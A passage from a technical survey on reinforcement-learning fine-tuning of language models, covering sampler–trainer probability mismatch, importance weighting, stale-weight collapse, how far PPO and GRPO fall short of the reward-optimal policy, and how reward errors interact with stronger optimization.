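so the data are off-policy even when both programs hold identical weights.

### Importance weights on long responses

The standard correction multiplies each response's contribution by its importance weight,

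$$w(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}=\prod_t\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)}.$$

If the sampler produces a response twice as often as the trainer would, that response gets a weight of one half. This weighting restores the correct average exactly, but it adds noise, because a few responses with large weights can dominate a batch. The effective sample size as a share of the batch, $1/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$, falls as this noise grows.

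If the two log probabilities differ at each token by an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.02, then over $T$ tokens the standard deviation of $\log w$ is $0.02\sqrt T$. The effective sample size, as a fraction of the actual number of samples, is $e^{-0.0004\,T}$.

| Tokens in the response | Typical factor between the two probabilities | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
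| 100 | 1.2 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 7.4 | 2% |

A batch of 1,000 long responses then carries about as much information as 18 responses from a matched sampler, although the programs differ by only about 2% on a typical token.

Developers therefore usually weight each token separately. These weights stay closer to 1, but they correct only the choice of the next token and don't account for the sampler reaching some texts more often than the trainer would. Truncated importance sampling also caps the weight, often at 2, and masked importance sampling drops tokens or responses whose weight is too large. Both methods reduce noise but reintroduce some of the bias.

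### A training run without mismatch

It is hard to tell from an ordinary run whether a mismatch between the sampler's and trainer's token probabilities caused a collapse or only accompanied it. Zhong and colleagues settled this by building VeXact, a sampler whose token probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. VeXact runs the trainer's model code and does every addition in the same order whatever the batch size.

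Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30B mixture-of-experts model, was trained on mathematics with REINFORCE in two runs that differed only in the sampler. Both runs used one update per batch and no clipping. With the ordinary sampler, training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the matched sampler, both kept improving, and reached 0.753 for training reward and 0.534 for AIME 2024. A dense 1.7B model, which has no experts to select, was also unstable with the ordinary sampler and much steadier with the matched one.

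In the GRPO runs on the 1.7B model, training reward stayed around 0.93 with the matched sampler. Without it, the result depended on whether the trainer or the sampler supplied the old token probabilities for PPO's ratio. When the trainer recomputed them, reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then dropped almost to zero by about step 1,665. When the run used the probabilities the sampler had recorded, reward fell to about 0.4 and went no lower. Zhong and colleagues reached the same conclusion with other random seeds, another dataset and a small Llama model.

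The usual monitors gave little warning. In the run that recomputed the probabilities, two estimates of the KL divergence between the new and old policies stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, while reward was already falling. Those estimates compared two of the trainer's own policies, so they did not measure the trainer's disagreement with the sampler. The estimates did rise in the run that used the sampler's recorded probabilities, but the loss in that run did not spike as reward declined.

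### Does mismatch change the objective?

Zhong and colleagues conclude that mismatch between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities changes the effective optimization problem. If the trainer recomputes the old probabilities, it treats the tokens as if it had sampled them itself. They found that this shifts the tokens' contributions to the loss, and that the shift is larger when the advantage is negative. Using the probabilities the sampler recorded fixes the denominator of the ratio, but the gradient still passes through the trainer's probabilities, so an update that raises the trainer's probability of a good token may not make the sampler produce it more often.

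One experiment checked old responses again after each update. In the first ten steps of training on grade-school mathematics, 17.3% of token probabilities moved the wrong way, falling when the token's advantage was positive or rising when it was negative. Shared parameters can also cause such reversals, but none occurred with matched software. The 17.3% counts tokens regardless of how far their probabilities moved, so it may include many changes small enough for rounding to reverse.

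Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, describe a related deployment gap. Users receive responses from an inference engine, but training adjusts the model's parameters to suit the trainer's probabilities, and the best parameters for one need not be the best for the other. Exact importance weights do not remove this gap, because they make the objective the expected reward under the trainer's policy. That objective is well defined but differs slightly from the intended one, which is the expected reward under the inference engine's policy. Without importance weights, the average update need not be the gradient of any function.

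The deployment gap is probably too small to explain a collapse by itself. Qi and colleagues sampled a 1.5B reasoning model at different numerical precisions, and it scored 29.9% on AIME 2024 in BF16 and 30.9% and 28.4% in two more precise formats. Changing the precision of a trained model hardly affected its reward. For reward to fall by more than half, the error has to build up during training.

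### How a small error accumulates

Marek and Ryabinin explain the accumulation by splitting the average update at a given point in the text. Let $g=\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$ be the gradient for the sampled token and $R$ the final reward. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[R\,g]=\mathbb{E}_\mu[R]\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[g]+\mathrm{Cov}_\mu(R,g).$$

The covariance depends on which tokens led to more reward, so it carries the learning signal. The other term, called drift, is zero on-policy because $g$ averages to zero under the policy's own probabilities. When the sampler's probabilities differ from the policy's, drift trains the policy to imitate the sampler, at a rate proportional to the average reward.

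The policy never matches the sampler it imitates, because the sampler keeps receiving the trainer's new weights. Imitating a fixed sampler would be harmless, since the policy would match it and stop changing. Suppose that a policy chooses between two tokens at 50% each, every response earns a reward of 1, and the sampler's log odds for the first token are always 0.1 below the trainer's. Equal rewards give the policy nothing to learn, but each update on average lowers the trainer's probability for the first token, and copying the weights then lowers the sampler's. At a step size of 1, the trainer's probability falls to 10% after about 135 updates. If the sampler kept its original weights, the trainer's probability would settle at 47.5%.

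Errors in a baseline are guaranteed to cancel only for tokens sampled from the policy being trained, so drift also breaks this guarantee. Subtracting the exact value of each state would remove the drift. GRPO's group average removes only part of the drift, because the average is the same at every token while the chance of success changes from token to token.

An experiment with Qwen3-1.7B on the number game Countdown supports the moving-target idea. With a fixed sampler, training was stable only when rewards were 1 and 0. When the sampler received every update but had slightly altered weights, training was least stable with those rewards, and group-centred rewards did best.

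Marek and Ryabinin's remedy, score centering, subtracts $\mathbb{E}_\mu[g]$ from $g$ at every token, which makes the drift zero. They tested it on the 30B model with increasingly coarse samplers. With 8-bit floating-point sampling, even uncorrected training was stable for 800 steps. At the coarsest setting, score centering reached 30% training accuracy, truncated importance weights reached 12%, and every other method ended below 5%. Removing only the drift stabilized these runs, so drift probably caused the instability.

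These tests used much more mismatch than developers would normally accept. Marek and Ryabinin treat severe mismatch over a short run as a stand-in for mild mismatch over a long one, which is an extrapolation. If it holds, it would explain why, as they note, a team at Microsoft saw runs diverge despite trying to keep mismatch low, while another group found 8-bit sampling stable with per-token importance weights.

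### Stale data in asynchronous training

A second source of off-policy data is the sampler's outdated weights in asynchronous systems. These systems accept stale responses because waiting for the slowest response would leave processors idle.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, measured how much staleness ordinary GRPO tolerates. They trained 1B and 3B Llama models on MATH and gave the sampler new weights every 8, 16 or 32 updates. The table shows the number of updates after which each run collapsed. The results were the same for both models.

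| Learning rate | Every 8 updates | Every 16 | Every 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.0000005 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 0.0000002 | stable | 160 | 160 |
| 0.0000001 | stable | stable | 320 |

Whether a run collapses depends on the learning rate multiplied by the interval between refreshes of the sampler's weights, because that product determines how far the policy can move between refreshes. Among the runs that collapse, the timing depends only on the learning rate. The times in the last column are accurate only to within 32 updates, because the method could detect a collapse only when the sampler received new weights, so they agree less exactly than they appear to. Most settings were also run only once.

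Many of the collapsing runs improved first. Halving the learning rate can therefore double the period of improvement without making the run stable, and a developer who stops training before the collapse would wrongly conclude that the change had fixed the problem. The similarity of successive gradients, a proposed warning sign, was also of limited use. In runs near the stability boundary, it fell to the level of a stable run and rose again only around the collapse.

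Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured staleness and numerical mismatch separately. They did an extra pass through the trainer with the sampler's old weights, which splits the gap in log probability exactly into numerical mismatch, caused by software, and staleness, caused by the age of the weights. Over 40 updates, the numerical mismatch of an 8-bit sampler stayed near 0.02 per token. Staleness grew a hundredfold, because each biased update moved the policy further from the sampler and made the next update more biased.

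The two sources need different corrections. The table gives accuracy on Countdown for Qwen3-0.6B, which started at 8.2% and reached 46.5% with on-policy training.

| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centering removes the drift but still measures the learning signal on the sampler's choices, which becomes a problem when the sampler and the trained policy are far apart. Importance weights correct for this until they become too noisy. On a 1.7B model, the effective sample size of the per-token weights fell below one half at update 11, the same update at which the run began to depart from on-policy training. Its final accuracy was 0.5%, compared with 33.4% before training. Li and colleagues then combined centering and clipping with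 a rule that refreshes the sampler whenever the effective sample size falls below one half. Each run needed only one refresh in 40 updates, and average accuracy reached 51.9%, compared with 57.6% for on-policy training.

Numerical mismatch may grow in longer runs. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that it was stable in a dense 8B model but rose throughout training in a 30B mixture-of-experts model, at both 8-bit and 16-bit precision.

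### How well the remedies work

Some remedies, such as switching from BF16 to FP16, reduce the disagreement itself. FP16, another 16-bit format, keeps three more bits of precision, so its rounding is eight times finer. Qi and colleagues call BF16 the root cause, and found that switching to FP16 made training more stable across several algorithms and model families, including a mixture-of-experts model. But in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from FP16 on three mixture-of-experts models. One of them, Qwen1.5-MoE, averaged 31.0% on five mathematics benchmarks with or without FP16.

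In mixture-of-experts models, the choice of experts may matter more than rounding. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, recorded how the sampler routed each token and made the trainer reuse those routes. This reduced the mismatch and stabilized training, and they identify routing as the primary source of instability. Yu and colleagues' measurements partly support this. Most of the differences they measured were small, but a few were extreme, and these grew as the two programs chose different experts in more layers. Routing cannot be the whole explanation, since dense models, which have no expert routing, also collapse.

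The extreme differences are also what makes exact importance weights so noisy. In a trained model, tokens with weights above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the weights' variance. Yu and colleagues show that the weight depends on the trainer's probability $p$ for the token as well as on the disagreement:

$$w=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the difference in log odds between the programs. If the trainer's odds are ten times the sampler's, a token with $p=0.3$ gets a weight of 7.3, but one with $p=0.99$ gets only 1.09. A fixed cap of 2 would therefore cut the weights of uncertain tokens and ignore an equal disagreement about confident ones. Capping $\varepsilon$ instead gave the best average on all three models. On Qwen1.5-MoE it reached 34.8%, compared with 32.5% for exact per-token weights and 31.4% for the fixed cap. On the strongest model, all the methods scored within two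 points of each other.

Small changes to such a rule can ruin it. When Yu and colleagues also raised the smallest weights, the average fell to 6.0%, below the untrained model's 28.9%. The smallest weights belong to tokens that the sampler produced but to which the trainer assigns low probability, so raising them strengthens updates on what may be the sampler's mistakes.

Evidence on whether importance weights prevent collapse is mixed. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several versions on a 4B model that collapsed at about step 300 without correction. Most versions only delayed the collapse, and those runs then failed more completely than the uncorrected one. Only per-token truncation prevented it. In the GRPO experiments by Zhong and colleagues, runs that combined per-token truncation with rejecting whole responses that had accumulated too much mismatch stayed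 close to the matched run. They point out that developers who have no matched run for comparison must set the thresholds largely by trial and error.

Zhang and colleagues treat mismatch as an optimization problem. In their run, mismatch and gradient size rose together, and cutting the learning rate to a tenth kept mismatch low without any change to the software. They infer that training moves the weights into regions where rounding errors have larger effects. Their learning-rate schedule uses response length as a warning sign. At around step 100, average length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. They prove an upper bound on the error in the uncorrected gradient that grows with the square of the length, so tripling the length raises the bound ninefold. Repeatedly halving the learning rate, starting some time after the jump, stabilized 4B and 8B models and improved their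 best validation scores. Song and colleagues' results suggest testing such a schedule well past the original point of collapse, in case it only delays the failure.

A different approach accepts off-policy data and chooses an objective that suits them. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, penalize the KL divergence from the sampler's policy instead of from the original model. They then fit the formula for the reward-optimal policy by regression, minimizing

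$$\Big(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}-r(x,y)+\hat V(x)\Big)^2,\qquad \hat V(x)=\lambda\log\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}e^{r(x,y_i)/\lambda}.$$

If $\hat V$ is accurate, the optimal policy minimizes this loss whichever policy generated the responses, so the method needs no importance weights. It worked with responses from policies more than 400 updates old. It beat importance-weighted GRPO on three sets of competition problems and matched a published GRPO-trained coding model using about a third as many training responses.

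Training becomes more stable, but it also optimizes a different objective. Each time the sampler receives new weights, the penalty is reset to measure distance from the new policy, as in the iterative version of GRPO.

### Loud and quiet failure

A developer can see the collapses above because the reward falls, even if the loss and the KL estimates look normal. A failure is harder to see when the reward looks normal but the updates are wrong or the model is worse than it should be.

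*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports a bug in TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models. One line in the library's GRPO code replaced each token's ratio with an average over the whole response when correcting the KL penalty. The gradients were wrong, but the loss went down and the policy appeared to improve on its evaluations. The case is clear evidence that normal curves can hide an incorrect update, but much weaker evidence that the resulting model behaved differently in any way that mattered.

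Lost performance is better documented. An uncorrected run can improve throughout and still finish below a run that used the same reward with better software. In the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, a dense 8B model trained with an 8-bit sampler and no correction was noticeably less accurate than one trained with a 16-bit sampler, and truncated importance weights closed the gap. On Qwen1.5-MoE, uncorrected training raised the untrained model's average by two points, while training with the best correction raised it by nearly six. The uncorrected run's reward curve alone would not have revealed the shortfall in either case.

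Mismatch could also change how a model behaves without changing its score. Li and colleagues looked for such changes by comparing next-token probabilities between trained models, using the distance between two on-policy runs that differed only by chance as a baseline. With an 8-bit sampler and no correction, the trained model's distance from on-policy training was 12.7 times the baseline. With importance weights, score centering or both, the distance was 0.7 to 1.1 times the baseline, so any effect of the sampler was no larger than the effect of chance. These runs lasted only 40 updates on a 0.6B model.

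That comparison can miss a failure because it uses texts generated by the starting model. In two runs with a stale 1.7B sampler and no refresh, accuracy fell below its starting level and answers shrank to about 26 tokens, while the measured distance stayed normal. The policy had changed on texts that the old sampler almost never generated. The problem was visible in the trained models' own responses, where about 90% of the divergence from the starting model came from tokens that the starting model gave a probability below 0.001, compared with at most 14% before the collapse.

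## How close do trained models come to the reward-optimal policy?

The standard objective is expected reward minus a KL penalty. The optimal policy for this objective has a known formula, so we can calculate how much more reward a trained model could have earned. In the most direct test, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO and GRPO achieved about half to three quarters of the possible gain. Some of the shortfall comes from the algorithms, and some may come from limits on what a single network can learn.

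### The best reward at each KL distance

Solved for the reward, the formula for $\pi^*$ is $r=\lambda\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\lambda\log Z$. The average of the right-hand side over responses from $\pi^*$ is $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\lambda\log Z$. Over responses from the reference model, it is $-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi^*)+\lambda\log Z$. Subtracting the second average from the first removes $Z$ and gives the gain in expected reward:

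$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]=\lambda\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi^*)\big].$$

In the three-response example with $\lambda=0.5$, the two divergences are 1.213 and 1.233. Half their sum is 1.22, which matches the rise in expected reward from 0.40 to 1.62.

No other policy can earn more than $\pi^*$ at the same KL divergence from the reference model, because it would then beat $\pi^*$ on the penalized objective. Varying $\lambda$ therefore traces out a curve of the highest reward any policy can earn at each KL divergence. The slope of this curve at each point is the corresponding $\lambda$, so the same gain in reward requires a larger increase in KL as the policy moves away from the reference model. Earlier work had only an upper bound that grows with the square root of the KL divergence, and real policies might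 not be able to reach it.

### Estimating the limit without training

The optimal policy only reweights the responses of the reference model, so we can estimate its reward without training it. If $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are samples from the reference model, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]\approx\frac{\sum_i r_i\,e^{r_i/\lambda}}{\sum_i e^{r_i/\lambda}},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\approx\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]}{\lambda}-\log\frac1n\sum_i e^{r_i/\lambda}.$$

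Ten samples with seven As, two Bs and one C would reproduce the example exactly. But about 35% of sets of ten contain no C, and the estimated reward then can't exceed 1. Small samples therefore tend to make the limit look lower than it is. This is worst when $\lambda$ is small, because nearly all the weight then falls on the few best responses.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues drew 10,000 responses per prompt. Their curves from 1,000 and 10,000 samples nearly overlap except at the far end. The estimated KL divergence cannot exceed $\log n$, which is 9.21 for 10,000 samples, and one of their two curves stops at 9.14. At that point, the estimate depends almost entirely on the best sample for each prompt.

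### PPO and GRPO against the limit

The experiments covered two tasks. In the first, Pythia-1B, a small open model, summarized Reddit posts. In the second, Zephyr-7B had to respond safely to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. In each task, a reward model the same size as the policy scored the responses. The comparison also included best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses (up to 10,000) from the untrained model and keeps the one with the highest reward.

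The table shows each method's largest reward gain within the range of the estimated limit. Percentages are shares of the largest possible gain.

| | Safety, 7B model | Summaries, 1B model |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 (98%) | 0.385 (99%) |
| GRPO, best run | 2.117 (77%) | 0.282 (73%) |
| PPO, run chosen for comparison | 2.084 (75%) | 0.187 (48%) |

Two other PPO runs on summaries reached 0.212 and 0.214, but the paper left them out of the main comparison because their rewards were so noisy. The maxima in the table can occur at different KL distances. At equal distances, best-of-N was on or near the limit, while PPO and GRPO were substantially below it at every distance.

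The three-response example shows why best-of-N does so well. The best of four samples is A 24% of the time, B 42% and C 34%. This policy has an expected reward of 1.10 at a KL divergence of 0.47, and the maximum for any policy at that divergence is 1.15.

At the far end of the curve, where $\lambda$ is very small, best-of-N agrees closely with the estimated limit partly because of how the limit is estimated. The estimate there is close to the reward of the best of 10,000 samples, which is almost what best-of-N measures when N is 10,000. The true limit could be higher, which would weaken the case for best-of-N but make the shortfall of PPO and GRPO larger.

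The numbers also give a lower bound on the PPO policy's KL divergence from the optimal policy $\pi^*$. In the safety task, the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ was 0.02. Best-of-N gained 2.72 in reward with a KL divergence of at most 9.21, so it gained at least 2.54 after the penalty. The optimal policy must do at least as well, while PPO gained at most 2.08 even before the penalty. Since PPO's shortfall is $\lambda$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$, that divergence was more than 22. Its divergence from the reference model was at most 9.14, so by this measure PPO ended closer to the reference model than to the optimum. However, such a small penalty makes the optimal policy almost deterministic, so any variety in the trained policy adds a lot to the divergence. The missing quarter of the reward gain is a fairer measure of the lost performance.

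### Could the network have done better?

Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that current RL methods have a structural limitation. But their experiment used small models from 2023, and tuning mattered. Among 13 PPO runs on the safety task, the largest gain ranged from 0.92 to 2.08, so a wider search might have found a better run. The 13 GRPO runs were much closer together, between 1.89 and 2.12, even though the penalty coefficient varied almost sevenfold. Poor tuning is therefore a less convincing explanation for GRPO, although those runs covered only a narrow range of learning rates. (GRPO would also miss this optimum with perfect optimization, because its updates balance at a different policy.)

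Longer training might not have closed the gap. Some runs stopped moving away from the reference model before reaching the end of the measured range, and others moved back and forth within a narrow band of KL values.

The limit also assumes that the policy can choose any distribution over responses for each prompt separately. A network shares its parameters across prompts, so there may be no parameter setting that produces the optimal policy. The success of best-of-N does not show that a trained network could do as well. Best-of-N can score 10,000 responses with the reward model before choosing one, while a trained network has to write a high-scoring response on its first attempt without seeing any scores.

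Training the same network with a different algorithm can help separate the algorithm's effect from the network's. In *Beyond Importance Sampling*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026) replaced PPO's probability ratio with a smooth weight between 0 and 1 that depends on both the previous policy and the reference model. They trained a 1.5B Qwen model on human preferences, with three random seeds. Their method achieved 14.8% more reward than PPO with 16% lower KL divergence, and more reward than GRPO with less than half the KL divergence. The network could therefore reach a better trade-off than PPO or GRPO achieved, at least with the settings used for them, but how much better is unknown.

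### Rewards that barely distinguish the policy's responses

Training can also stall because the objective is nearly flat around the current policy. The policy gradient is the average of $(r-\mathbb{E}[r])\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

$$\|\nabla J\|\le \mathrm{SD}(r)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\log\pi_\theta\|^2},$$

where $\mathrm{SD}(r)$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's own responses. If those responses all score about the same, the gradient is close to zero, whether they are excellent or terrible. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proved a result of this kind for language models and extended it to PPO. Adam doesn't solve the problem. It rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts with little variation in reward still contribute almost nothing compared with the others.

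Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that low reward variance makes the higher derivatives of the objective small as well as the gradient, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training begins. With exact gradients and very small steps, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the initial reward variance. If the variance is one thousandth as large, this minimum time is ten times longer.

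A reward model can therefore rank every response correctly and still be nearly useless for training. Suppose it gives A, B and C rewards of 0, 0.01 and 2, and the policy produces A 80% of the time, B almost 20% and C once in a million. The standard deviation of the reward is less than 0.005, so training hardly changes the policy. Yet with $\lambda=0.1$, the reward-optimal policy would answer C 99.8% of the time, because the formula for $\pi^*$ includes C's reward even though training may never sample C.

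Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8B Pythia model with several reward models, all adjusted to the same overall scale, and used a strong existing reward model to stand in for the true reward. One of the rewards ranked responses exactly as the true reward did but compressed the differences between them, so it was perfectly accurate but had a variance of only 0.11 over the initial policy's responses. Training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with a reward model that ranked only 66% of the policy's responses correctly but had a variance of 0.63. Across the reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in training reward after one pass through the data, while accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.76. There were too few reward models for the exact correlations to mean much, and one of them was compressed on purpose.

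For about the first two passes, training on a less accurate reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. These runs omitted GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would have enlarged the small differences.

When a checker returns only 0 or 1, the variance of the reward is largest at a success rate of 50%. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) targets that rate when choosing what to train on. In its software-engineering runs, many groups of eight attempts had only one success or only one failure, even after a filter had removed groups with identical rewards.

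### Tests without a KL penalty

Without a penalty, the optimal policy is the one that earns the highest possible reward. For most tasks nobody knows what that policy is, but Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a text game in which they could calculate it. The player has to open a locked chest. A key normally works on 80% of tries, but in a few games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. If 5% of locks have changed, the probability that this one has is 21% after the key fails once and 57% after it fails twice. Switching to the hammer earns more reward on average when that probability is above about 44%, so the optimal policy always retries the key after one failure and always switches after two.

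They trained models with about 10 million parameters from scratch on games by a player who switched with exactly these probabilities, then applied GRPO without a KL penalty or division by the standard deviation. Training closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the starting model and the optimal policy, but the models' behavior remained further from optimal than their reward. After two failures, the model's preference for the hammer rose from 56% to 77%, while the optimal policy would choose it every time. A choice at 57% is close to break-even, so mistakes there reduce reward only slightly and training corrects them slowly. A model can therefore get nearly the maximum reward while often making choices that the optimal policy would never make.

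The results were much worse when the starting model rarely switched. None of 90 runs learned the right switch when it appeared in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions in the pretraining games. GRPO instead cut the model's small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half, because the key usually worked and kept earning rewards.

Whether a run succeeded depended on the expected number of groups containing at least one attempt that used the hammer and won. If $q_i$ is the starting model's chance of doing this in one attempt at problem $i$, and each group has $N$ attempts, that number is

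$$\sum_i \big[1-(1-q_i)^N\big].$$

A run had a 10% chance of learning to switch with 10 such groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with 80. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave the 1-in-232 case four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs succeeded, and the formula had predicted 15.1. The networks could therefore represent the better policy, and had failed earlier because they got too little training for such a rare action. The number of groups still predicted success across models of 1.3 to 85 million parameters, though the number required changed with the model and the training settings. Nobody has established whether a similar number applies to models thousands of times larger.

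Large shortfalls also appear on ordinary mathematics problems. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B Qwen model without a KL penalty, using six algorithms that included PPO and GRPO. They compared the trained models' accuracy on a single attempt with the share of problems that the untrained model solved at least once in 256 attempts. The optimal policy would solve all of those problems on every attempt, since the model can already produce a right answer to each. The trained models fell short of this standard by 42.6 to 43.9 percentage points across the six algorithms.

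Some of those 256 attempts may have reached the right answer by luck. But when Yue and colleagues read the untrained model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it solved, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems. The comparison also used problems outside the training set, so part of the gap is a failure to generalize. Even on the training problems, though, accuracy rose only from 26.1% to 42.5%.

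Training can move a policy away from the optimum on some prompts. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) gave a 7B model and its RL-trained version 256 attempts at each of 200 grade-school problems. The original model solved all 200 at least once, and the trained version solved 195. But a trained model can also solve more problems over many attempts than the original. On one category of agent tasks in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the trained model solved 81% of problems within 64 attempts, compared with 77% for the original. The optimal policy must do at least as well as either model, so the true shortfall can be larger than Yue and colleagues measured.

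### Larger runs

More computation might close the gap. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on training without a KL penalty, including 100,000 on a single 8B model. They fitted the success rate $R$ on held-out mathematics problems after an amount of computation $C$ with the curve

$$R=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B},$$

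where $R_0$ is the starting success rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half the gain and $B$ controls how steep the curve is. Curves fitted to the first half of a run predicted the second half well.

Their best recipe on the 8B model had a ceiling of 0.61, but the ceiling varied by recipe. In one comparison, computing the network's last layer at higher precision, which reduces the mismatch between sampler and trainer, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Three repeats of their final recipe differed by only about 0.02. The policy that leveled off near 0.52 was therefore not the best available to that network, even though its reward curve had the usual shape of a finished run.

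A ceiling of 0.61 is not necessarily optimal either. It rose when the model could write longer responses and was much higher for a larger mixture-of-experts model, so part of the gap to a perfect score reflects limits on length and network size. The choice of algorithm also seems to matter less once training is stable. When Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from their final recipe, most versions approached similar ceilings and differed mainly in how quickly they reached them. Even the precision change made little difference to the 8B model in that setting. This could mean that stable methods all come close to what the network can achieve, or that they share a limitation, such as learning only from the responses they sample.

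### Differences between random seeds

Repeated runs usually end with similar average scores. Three GRPO runs of a 7B model in *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) averaged 58.9% on six math benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 0.44 points. Three runs in *WinDOM* (2026), which trains models to find items on a computer screen, started from identical weights and differed by at most 0.9 points on each test.

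Policies with similar scores can behave differently. In *QLPO* (2026), three GRPO runs of a 7B reasoning model had an average accuracy of 68.7% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, but their average response length was 9,256 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,076. When neither the reward nor a penalty fixes the length, it can vary considerably by chance without reducing accuracy. Success over many attempts also varies more than average accuracy. On AIME problems, three GRPO runs in *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) had single-attempt accuracies between 7.6% and 8.7%, while the share of problems they solved at least once in 256 attempts ranged from 43.3% to 47.8%.

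Agreement between seeds is weak evidence that training has found the optimum, since every run may stop short of it for the same reason. Seeds can also disagree when the best behavior is rare at the start. In one set of 210 runs of the lock game, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine kinds of obstacle, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some. Runs with identical settings could end at either extreme. If each run has a 50% chance of success, three seeds will all agree a quarter of the time, and the result will look more reliable than it is.

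## Would a better optimizer bring a model closer to what was intended?

A better optimizer brings a model closer to what the developers intended when the responses that further training would favour are ones the developers also prefer. If the reward function scores those responses too highly, a better optimizer moves the model further from what they intended, and a run that falls short of the reward-optimal policy can produce the better model.

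### One wrong reward

The table uses the version of the three-response example in which C's reward of 2 is a mistake, so the intended reward is the probability of answering B. The last column shows what the same λ would have achieved with a correct reward.

| λ | Training reward at the optimum | Intended reward there | Intended reward with a correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
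| 1 | 1.02 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 1.96 | 0.04 | 0.93 |

The intended reward peaks near λ = 1. Below that, the two rewards move in opposite directions. A developer who chose λ = 0.25 and solved the problem exactly would end up with a worse model than the untrained one.

Now replace the exact solution with gradient ascent on the training reward, without a penalty, using exact gradients and a step size of 0.01.

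| Updates | Training reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| 350 | 1.01 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 1.30 | 0.32 |
| limit | 2.00 | 0 |

After 350 updates, the policy has almost the same training reward and KL divergence as the exact optimum for λ = 1, but it answers B 37% of the time, compared with 27% for the optimum. The policy gradient multiplies each response's advantage by its probability, so training favours B, which started out twice as common as C.

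That result was lucky, because it depended on which reward was wrong. Suppose instead that the mistake is in B's reward and C's reward of 2 is correct. The intended reward is then 0.63 after 350 updates, 0.75 at the exact optimum for λ = 1, and 2 if training runs to the end. The optimizer's bias towards common responses, which helped in the first case, hurts in this one.

### What an error does at the optimum

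Let $\nu(y)$ be the error in a response's reward, meaning its training reward minus its intended reward $r_{\mathrm{int}}(y)$. Let $\pi^*_{\mathrm{int}}$ be the policy that would be optimal for the intended reward at the same λ. The formula for the reward-optimal policy then gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\pi^*_{\mathrm{int}}(y)\,\frac{e^{\nu(y)/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_{\mathrm{int}}}[e^{\nu/\lambda}]},$$

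so the loss of intended reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_{\mathrm{int}}}\!\left[r_{\mathrm{int}}(y)\left(1-\frac{e^{\nu(y)/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_{\mathrm{int}}}[e^{\nu/\lambda}]}\right)\right].$$

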